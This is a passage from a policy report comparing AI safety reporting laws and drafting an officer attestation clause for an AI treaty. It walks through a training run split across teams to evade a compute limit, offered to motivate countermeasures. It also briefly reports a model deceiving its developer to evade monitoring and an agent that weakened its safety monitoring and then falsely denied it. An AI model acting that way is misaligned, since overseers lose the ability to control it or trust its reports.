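*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send a state office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

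New York and Illinois copied most of this. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, normally 10²⁵ operations. Developers can comply by following a code of practice, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Before releasing a covered model in the EU, they must send the European AI Office a report that describes the model and explains why its risks are acceptable.

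The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create similar federal duties. The table describes its July 2026 text.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | When a false statement is unlawful | Who signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force | If it is materially false or misleading, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable | Nobody |
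| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Same as California | Nobody |
| Illinois Act | Starts January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Same as California | The outside lead auditor |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | If the developer intentionally or negligently gives the authorities incorrect or misleading information they have requested | Apparently nobody |
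| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | For reports on new models, if the developer "knowingly" makes it, with the same exception as California | Outside auditors and assessors |

### Good faith, and whose

The exception in the three state laws requires both good faith and a reasonable statement. If the chemical plant's statement fell under this rule, A and B could not claim good faith. C would struggle to claim it, and would fail the reasonableness requirement anyway for ignoring the foreman. D was honest but unreasonable, so the exception would not help D either. Only E's statement would be lawful. The rule is close to the British duty to take reasonable steps, except that the company pays the penalty instead of the person responsible. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for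 repeat violations.

California reached this wording by narrowing its bill, and New York by broadening its Act. An early version of California's bill had no exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. A California Assembly analysis lists the exception, which protects E, among later amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original Act prohibited only false statements that a developer made "knowingly", according to National Law Review. An amendment then extended the law to D.

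The FRONTIER Act would bring back "knowingly" for reports on new models. Its good-faith exception would almost never apply, since hardly anyone can knowingly make an inaccurate statement in good faith. The bill would also require the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor and report to the Commerce Department on what the assessor found. It is stricter about that report, where a material misrepresentation or omission could cost up to $1 million a day and the bill does not mention knowledge.

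Because nobody signs the report, it is unclear whose good faith counts. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model failed a safety test, a manager deletes the result from the draft, and the lawyer who publishes the report believes it is accurate. The developer could hardly rely on the lawyer's good faith, because a company generally answers for what its managers do at work. But if the result never reached the people writing the report, a court might have to decide whether to combine what different employees knew. The statement must also be reasonable, and a developer that publishes a safety report without asking its own evaluators has not met that requirement, whatever the report's writers believed.

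The laws also differ on when a developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that puts off investigating could argue that the deadline hasn't started. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's wording is similar. Under the Illinois and New York laws, C could not gain time by avoiding the telephone, because the foreman's warning probably supplied enough facts.

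### Signatures from outside and inside

From 2028, Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the framework and reporting rules. The lead auditor, who does not work for the developer, signs to certify the results. Assessors under the FRONTIER Act would certify more, including that their report is accurate and omits nothing material.

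Outside auditors have less reason than an employee to protect the developer, and under the Illinois Act neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But they start with no knowledge of the company and depend on what its staff show them. An auditor could easily end up in E's position, working diligently but deceived by doctored records, while the employee who supplied those records has signed nothing.

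A 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 would have required annual certification reports from developers. The version that legislators passed would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because he thought it targeted the largest models instead of the riskiest uses.

Another bill, SB 3444 in the Illinois General Assembly, includes a certification in which any materially false statement or omission would be a violation. The sentence creating that violation has no good-faith exception. Such a strict rule is easy to defend here because the developer certifies only that it has entered into a particular agreement.

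The chief executives and finance chiefs of listed AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already sign personal certifications under securities law, the Section 302 and Section 906 certifications. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026, and its officers will have to do the same once it files periodic reports as a listed company. If an annual report claims that the developer follows its safety framework, the Section 302 certification covers that claim. But securities law protects investors, so the claim has to matter to a reasonable investor. A developer can also publish its detailed risk reports on its website without including them in the filing.

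### Who would know about a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. It breaks the problem into four claims a verifier would need to confirm. For each claim, a different group of employees would probably know if it was false.

| Claim | Who would probably know if it was false |
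| --- | --- |
| The developer trained its declared models in the way it described | The engineers who ran the training and prepared the data |
| The test results it reported are accurate | The evaluators, and whoever chose which results to report |
| It has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres | The staff who allocate chips and run the data centres |
| It has no hidden data centres | The staff who buy chips and power, and the executives who approved the spending |

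No single job covers all four rows. A head of safety might be well placed to sign for the test results but know nothing about a second data centre. The finance chief would have to approve or overlook the cost of that data centre, but may be unable to tell whether an evaluator ran a test properly.

The number of people who work on a model is also a poor guide to how many would notice a violation. Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models lists more than a thousand contributors, but someone who improved the models' speech recognition had no particular reason to know how much computing the whole project used.

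Baker and colleagues include whistleblowing and staff interviews among six ways to verify an agreement. They consider both relatively simple but of uncertain effectiveness. Whether whistleblowing works depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty, and whether interviews work depends on how well those accomplices can lie.

Among these potential witnesses, SB 53 gives special whistleblower protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes many evaluators but probably not employees who buy chips, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. According to the California Assembly analysis, an amendment removed contractors from the bill's protections.

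A large developer must also let the covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must share those reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone a report accuses. This gives warnings a second route to the top, which many sub-certification systems lack. An officer who received a warning this way can't easily claim that it stayed with subordinates. But the law doesn't require officers to state that they read the reports, so an officer who never opens them still has much the same defence as an executive who never opens an engineer's report.

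### When AI agents do the work

AI developers increasingly use agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for their own research. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). As agents do more of the work, fewer people may know what any part of it involves.

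This could make violations much easier to hide. Suppose 20 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is about 64%. If agents do most of the work and only three people know, it falls to about 14%. An agent might refuse to help or raise an alarm itself, but the company controls its instructions and training.

Even honest managers may have to rely on an agent's account of its own work. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. An officer who signed based on that denial would be in a similar position to Carlos Abarca at TSB, who relied on a supplier's letter about its own readiness. Unlike that supplier, an agent has no contract or reputation to lose, and no court can punish it. A signer who uses an agent's report as a sub-certification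 therefore needs evidence that the agent did not produce, such as the monitoring system's own logs.

In other ways, agents could make deliberate ignorance harder to get away with. If B told an agent to hold back the laboratory results, the instruction would be in writing. If the warning in C's case had come as a stored message, the case would no longer depend on a foreman's memory. These records would help only if the company kept them and prevented the officer from editing them. Agents can also search a year of records quickly and cheaply, so a court might come to expect more of a "reasonable" inquiry than it does now.

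Whether a company knows what its AI systems have recorded is a harder legal question. An AI agent might log a training run that exceeded an agreed limit, and nobody might read the log. American courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. On that view, the log is more like an unopened letter than like something an employee knows.

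A Singapore case shows how one court treated a program simpler than an AI agent. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, let a trading program owned by a company called B2C2 sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and later argued that B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. No one at B2C2 was watching the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020 that, for a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. B2C2's programmer had not known that the buyers would be mistaken, so Quoine's argument failed. The court's approach is difficult to apply to an AI agent, because nobody has specified its responses in advance. If officers had a duty to review their agents' logs, a verifier could punish a failure to do so without having to decide what the company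 "knew".

### How METR tested Anthropic's statement

Most readers of a developer's risk report cannot compare it with what the company's staff believe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could do so at Anthropic in 2026. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company also showed METR a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

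In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own safety rules.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including data on computing and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. This estimate doesn't show that the August statement was wrong, because it covers a later period and measures how fast the models were improving,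 while the statement was about how much AI was speeding up research. The two versions of the August report are better evidence because they describe the same thing at the same time.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Its central estimate was below two, and Brinsa notes that the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. It also gave METR the document that revealed its doubts, which a company trying to deceive its evaluator would be unlikely to do. Those facts would support a claim of good faith under SB 53's exception. It would be harder to show that publishing the conclusion without the doubts was reasonable, since readers cared mainly about whether the factor had reached two.

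The check also had limits. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. But outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

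Comparing the public and private versions required far less access than the rest of METR's work, because an examiner would need only the two documents. The state laws would help an examiner make this comparison later, because a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep what it removed for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to send the unredacted version to the Commerce Department, but neither rule would preserve doubts that the developer's staff never wrote down.

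## Drafting an AI treaty attestation clause by clause

No treaty on AI requires company officers to sign attestations. The US and China agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In September, it was unclear what either side would have to report through the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

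### What published proposals would check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. The developer's government would first report it to the coalition's technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing.

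Governments would also register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and update the register at least every 90 days. The technical body could require data centre operators to declare what their chips are doing, and could have someone rerun the declared work to see whether the results match.

The articles on training and chips put these duties on governments and operators, but don't require any named person to vouch for a declaration. The report on a training run is made before the run, so its figure for operations is a forecast, like the supplier's letter that Carlos Abarca relied on at TSB. Inspectors may monitor the run, which partly compensates for this. But a government has to report an illegal run only when it "discovers" one, so it may be able to avoid the duty by not looking.

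Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblower programmes mainly to enforce a ban on certain AI research. They think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research. Baker and colleagues think both methods could also help to check training runs, test results and data centres. Interviewers might catch a violation when two employees' accounts don't match. Whistleblowers would report privately to the verifier, on a narrow set of subjects.

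Baker and colleagues also think methods that rely on staff could be ready soonest, because the devices that would monitor chips still need a lot of research. Attestations need no new technology either. They would also make interviews more useful, because if an officer has signed a list of the people questioned and their answers, an interviewer can ask the same people the same questions and compare the answers.

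### Four true reports of one illegal run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is three times the limit and, by Scher and colleagues' figures, about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The research director divides the job between four teams. The first team trains the model for a month and saves its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second team loads those weights and continues training, and the third and fourth do the same in turn.

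| Team | What it starts from | Operations it reports | Running total for the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Nothing | 7.5 × 10²³ | 7.5 × 10²³ |
| Second | The first team's weights | 7.5 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Third | The second team's weights | 7.5 × 10²³ | 2.25 × 10²⁴ |
| Fourth | The third team's weights | 7.5 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to do 10²² operations. At that rate, each team needs about 300 chips for its month, a small fraction of the chips in a large data centre.

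Every team leader's report is true, and every figure is a quarter below the limit. The director, who knows the whole plan, signs nothing and tells the later teams only that they are starting from "a company model". The chief executive, who has read all four reports but never heard of the plan, signs a statement that is also true: "To the best of my knowledge, none of our training runs exceeded 10²⁴ operations." If a court asks whether the chief executive made a meaningful inquiry, the chief executive can point to the four signed reports.

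Deleting the qualifier would make the chief executive's statement false, so the verifier could act against the developer as soon as it found the fourth set of weights, but the deletion would not require anyone to look for them.

Adding up the four reports would not be enough either. At the kitchen-equipment company, the total exposed the problem because every region's returns counted toward one profit figure. But an AI developer could lawfully run ten unrelated projects that together used 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a large total does not prove a violation. Someone has to trace where each model's starting weights came from and add up the operations along that chain.

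The split run would break the draft treaty whether its four stages count as one run or the last three count as further training of an existing model. As one run, they exceed 10²⁴ operations. As further training, each of the last three exceeds a separate limit of 10²³. The draft also restricts research on training methods designed to evade the limits, and inspectors who read the second team's code would probably notice that it loads existing weights. An attestation would matter more where foreign inspectors see less. Scher and colleagues allow for less physical access to facilities sensitive to national security, and a politically easier treaty might have no resident inspectors.

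### The model text

The clauses below were written for this report and draw on the laws discussed earlier. No government has adopted them. They cover only the limit on training, because statements about safety tests or hidden data centres would need other signers. The officer who controls the developer's AI chips signs the attestation every 90 days, when the government updates its register.

> I can stop any training run on the AI chips that the developer owns, rents or directs, except in the closed projects listed below. On the chips I control, no model has received more than 10²⁴ operations of training.

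This statement has no knowledge qualifier, so the verifier can show it is false by counting operations, without investigating what the officer believed. Leaving out the qualifier is fair here because the officer decides how people use these chips. It would be much less fair to ask the same officer to swear that nobody in the company has a secret data centre. The first sentence also makes it hard for a developer to put forward a junior employee, who would have to lie about having the power to stop a run.

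> Annex A lists every model we trained with more than 10²² operations, the weights it started from, and the operations used at each stage by any team or supplier. I am answerable for each model's total, even where other people calculated parts of it.

This clause covers the split run. The second row of the annex would have to name the first team's weights, and its total would be 1.5 × 10²⁴. If each team took 30 days, three teams would have finished by the first filing at 90 days. Developers should therefore also have to name the starting weights in the report they make before each run. A full text would need a second column for models that existed before the treaty, because the draft allows them much less further training.

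If no one person is answerable for the total, each of the four team leaders can truthfully say that the other teams' operations were not their concern, and the chief executive can say much the same about all four teams.

> Before signing, I compared the chip logs with the list of training runs and checked the source of each model's starting weights. I questioned the people named in Annex B about unreported training. I made one further check of my own choosing. Annex B gives the date and result of each check.

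An officer who signs this without checking lies about what they did, and the verifier can prove it by asking the people named in the annex. The additional check makes it harder for a dishonest director to predict which records to falsify.

> I have not told anyone to withhold or delay information about training, and I have made no arrangement that would keep it from me. I asked everyone named in Annex B whether anyone else had told them to withhold it, and I attach their answers.

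B cannot sign the first sentence, and neither can an officer who arranged years ago for a deputy to intercept awkward results. The American test for willful blindness probably doesn't cover that officer. The second sentence deals with subordinates who shield the officer without being asked. The officer can't vouch for what other people have said to each other, so the clause requires only a question and a record of the answers. It won't detect a company where everyone understands, without being told, that the boss dislikes bad news.

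> I attach in full every statement from a subordinate or supplier that I relied on, with its date and caveats. Each statement describes work that was finished when its author signed it, unless I have marked it otherwise.

At TSB, an executive presented a supplier's cautious forecast to the board as fact. Under this clause, the verifier, who takes the board's place here, would read the caveats in the supplier's own words. The officer would also have to notice when a letter described unfinished work, and would then have good reason to ask for a new one. The verifier should also receive any report that an AI agent writes about its own work, along with some evidence that the agent did not produce.

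> I did not have access to the following projects, which used the chips shown. For each project, a named person cleared to see it has signed this same attestation, given me its operation count to include in my totals, and told me whether any weights entered or left it.

AI developers do secret work for governments, and may keep some of their own research from most staff. An officer who can't see a project has to guess or leave it out, and a developer could hide a stage of the split run in a project left out this way. The cleared signer reveals very little about the project beyond a number and a yes or no about weights. If the answer is yes, the officer knows that two totals may need to be added.

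> If I learn of facts that suggest this attestation is wrong, I will tell the verifier within 72 hours, even if I have left this post.

The defence contractor MORSECORP took eleven months to correct its security score after learning it was wrong. The deadline here runs from the first signs of an error, much as in the Illinois law. Former officers may have signed confidentiality agreements, which the treaty would have to override.

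> I sign subject to the exceptions in Annex C.

Like New York's acknowledgment of noncompliance, this lets an officer who finds a problem just before the deadline file truthfully. The right to list exceptions is worth little unless the law protects it, so the treaty would need provisions of its own to go with the form:

> An officer knows a fact if the officer (a) is aware of it, (b) thinks it may well be true and chooses not to confirm it, or has arranged not to receive information of that kind, or (c) would have learned it from a proper inquiry. Only (a) and (b) can lead to prison. Anyone who deliberately causes a false attestation is liable as if they had signed it. An officer may list exceptions or refuse to sign. No employer or government may punish an officer for doing so honestly.

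The treaty defines knowledge because national courts define it so differently. Under (b), choosing not to ask counts as knowledge even if the officer took no outward step, and the risk only has to be real. Agule's objection to willful blindness, that it treats people as having known things they didn't, applies even more strongly to (c). Drafters who agree could make (c) a separate breach called "failure to inquire", with the same penalties, without losing anything.

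The rule against causing a false attestation is aimed at people like the research director. It would also have mattered at Volkswagen, where the managers who hid the software mostly left others to file the forms.

### How the text treats the five signers

Officers A to E at the AI developer closely parallel those at the chemical plant. A has read the director's plan. B hears from an engineer that the four runs are almost certainly a single run, and tells the computing staff to hold back the logs until after the filing date. C hears the same from the engineer and doesn't open the logs. D has heard nothing, but has a list on the desk showing that three of the four models started from existing weights, and never wonders why. E makes every check, but the director has falsified the records of where the weights came from.

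The table shows whether the officer would be liable under each standard. It uses the American tests for willful blindness and reckless disregard, and counts A's actual knowledge as enough under both.

| Signer | Bare qualifier | Willful blindness | Reckless disregard | Reasonable steps | Model text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with possible prison |
| B | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with possible prison |
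| C | Perhaps | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes, with possible prison |
| D | No | No | Unsettled | Yes | Yes, with a fine or a ban from office |
| E | No | No | No | No | No, but E must correct the statement |

The model text covers the same people as a duty to take reasonable steps, and its main advantage is that it makes a violation easier to prove. Under the British duty, an authority has to reconstruct what a manager did and then argue about what a competent manager would have done. Under the model text, the officer has already signed a list of what they did, so the verifier can start by checking whether the list is true.

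This changes C's position most, because the case no longer depends on the engineer's testimony. C either opened the logs and probably saw the problem, or signed a false statement about opening them. The engineer's evidence would still help show why.

D could also face a heavier penalty than the table suggests. If D made the listed checks but failed to see what they meant, D was careless, and a fine seems about right. If D falsely signed that they had made the checks, D knowingly lied about them and could go to prison, even without ever having suspected the split run. D could have avoided this seemingly harsh result just by reading the sentence before signing it.

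The table assumes that officers behave the same way under every standard, which is almost certainly wrong. Ideally, the text would lead C to open the logs and D to ask about the weights, so that neither signs anything false. Nobody has tested a combination of clauses like this one, so a verifier should try several versions before settling on one.

### Objections

A developer might appoint a signer whose real job is to take the blame. The text makes this difficult, because the signer must have the power to stop any run and because anyone who causes a false attestation is also liable. But a chief executive who gives the signer too few staff and too little time has not deliberately caused a false statement, and could still escape liability. One remedy is to have the chief executive sign a short statement with each attestation, saying that the signer received the staff, time and access they asked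 for. The chief executive would know if that statement were false. This would answer most of the objection, though the delegation experiments suggest that the public may still blame whoever signed.

The worry about paperwork is well founded, since a company's lawyers will always prefer a longer file. The exemption for training runs below 10²² operations would limit the paperwork by leaving out most small experiments. The verifier can also limit it by judging attestations on a full check of a sample rather than on their length. If it checks one in ten at random, a developer that files four times a year has about a 34% chance of at least one check in a year, and about a 72% chance within three years. Officers who expect someone to call the people in the annex have a reason to question those people and not just list them. Some effort would still be wasted, but that is not a reason to think the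 system would fail.

Some refusals to sign would help the verifier, because an officer who won't vouch for the totals has shown the verifier where to look. But cautious officers at honest companies will also refuse. Suppose one developer in twenty is hiding a violation, and officers refuse half the time at those developers and one time in twenty at the rest. Out of 1,000 requests to sign, about 25 would be refused at dishonest developers and about 48 at honest ones, so roughly a third of refusals would point to a real violation.

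These figures are invented, but they suggest that a refusal should lead to an inspection, not a penalty. If the developer then obstructs the inspectors, the verifier can draw a much stronger conclusion. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation practice can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, and that a treaty can also make the refusal itself a violation. A harder version of the objection is that good people may not want the post at all. Protecting E is the best answer, but people would believe in that protection only after a few fair decisions.

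Self-incrimination is a problem for the duty to correct. An officer who signs a false attestation in March and has to correct it in April may be confessing to a crime. The US Constitution protects people, though not companies, from having to give evidence against themselves, and many other countries have similar protections. The treaty could put the duty on the developer as well, so that a colleague could file the correction. It could also bar prosecutors from using a prompt correction as evidence against the person who made it, while still letting them use the logs, emails and other people's testimony.

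The drawback of that promise is that A might sign a false statement, wait to see whether anyone notices, and then correct it safely. Protecting only corrections made before the verifier starts asking questions would remove most of the benefit of waiting. The verifier would also rather have a late correction than none. This objection therefore calls for careful drafting, and in some countries a narrower duty, but it is not a reason to abandon the attestation.

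The attestation would contain less secret material than the draft treaty's other reports, which would give the technical body's staff supervised access to training code and data. Scher and colleagues propose to log that access and to stop inspectors from taking data away. The annexes raise a different risk, because Annex B names the people who understand a developer's chips and know where its weights are, and a foreign intelligence service would want that list. The verifier could receive only job titles in routine filings and see the names only when it examines a particular attestation. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since someone on the verifier's staff has to know whom to interview, and a leak from a body run jointly by rival powers seems quite likely over ten or twenty years. The risk is probably acceptable for ordinary commercial projects. Governments may not accept it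 for military ones, in which case the verifier would get only the cleared signer's number.

The text partly solves the problem of differences in national law, because most of its clauses describe actions. "An officer opened a log on 3 May" means the same thing in Chinese as in English, while "knowingly" and *mingzhi* do not match. Countries have also turned treaty duties into rules for private companies before. Scher and colleagues cite the law that the US passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention.

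Even if the treaty's definitions are uniform, the deterrent probably can't be. The same false attestation could bring three years in prison in one country and a reprimand in another, and each government would suspect the other of going easy on its own companies. The treaty could set minimum penalties and require each government to publish what it did about every false attestation, but it could hardly make a court convict.

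All of these replies depend on the officer's own government wanting the truth. If that government ordered the illegal run, the officer has to sign a false attestation, and the prosecutors who would normally punish lying will instead punish the officer for telling the truth. The protected right to refuse is then worthless, because the officer needs protection from the same government that grants it.

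The best reply is that the attestation would still make the violation harder to organise. The officer, the cleared signers and everyone named in Annex B would have to lie every 90 days, each knowing that the others were lying. Some of them might talk. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, and a person who has signed a false annex has something more definite to report than someone who only noticed odd activity in a data centre. But a determined government would choose its signers carefully, keep their number small, and watch them. It might also run the project in a military facility that no developer's attestation covers.

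This objection still holds. A state that suspects its rival of ordering violations would learn little from signatures the rival can compel. It would have to rely on its own inspectors, its intelligence services and whatever chip monitoring the two sides had agreed on.
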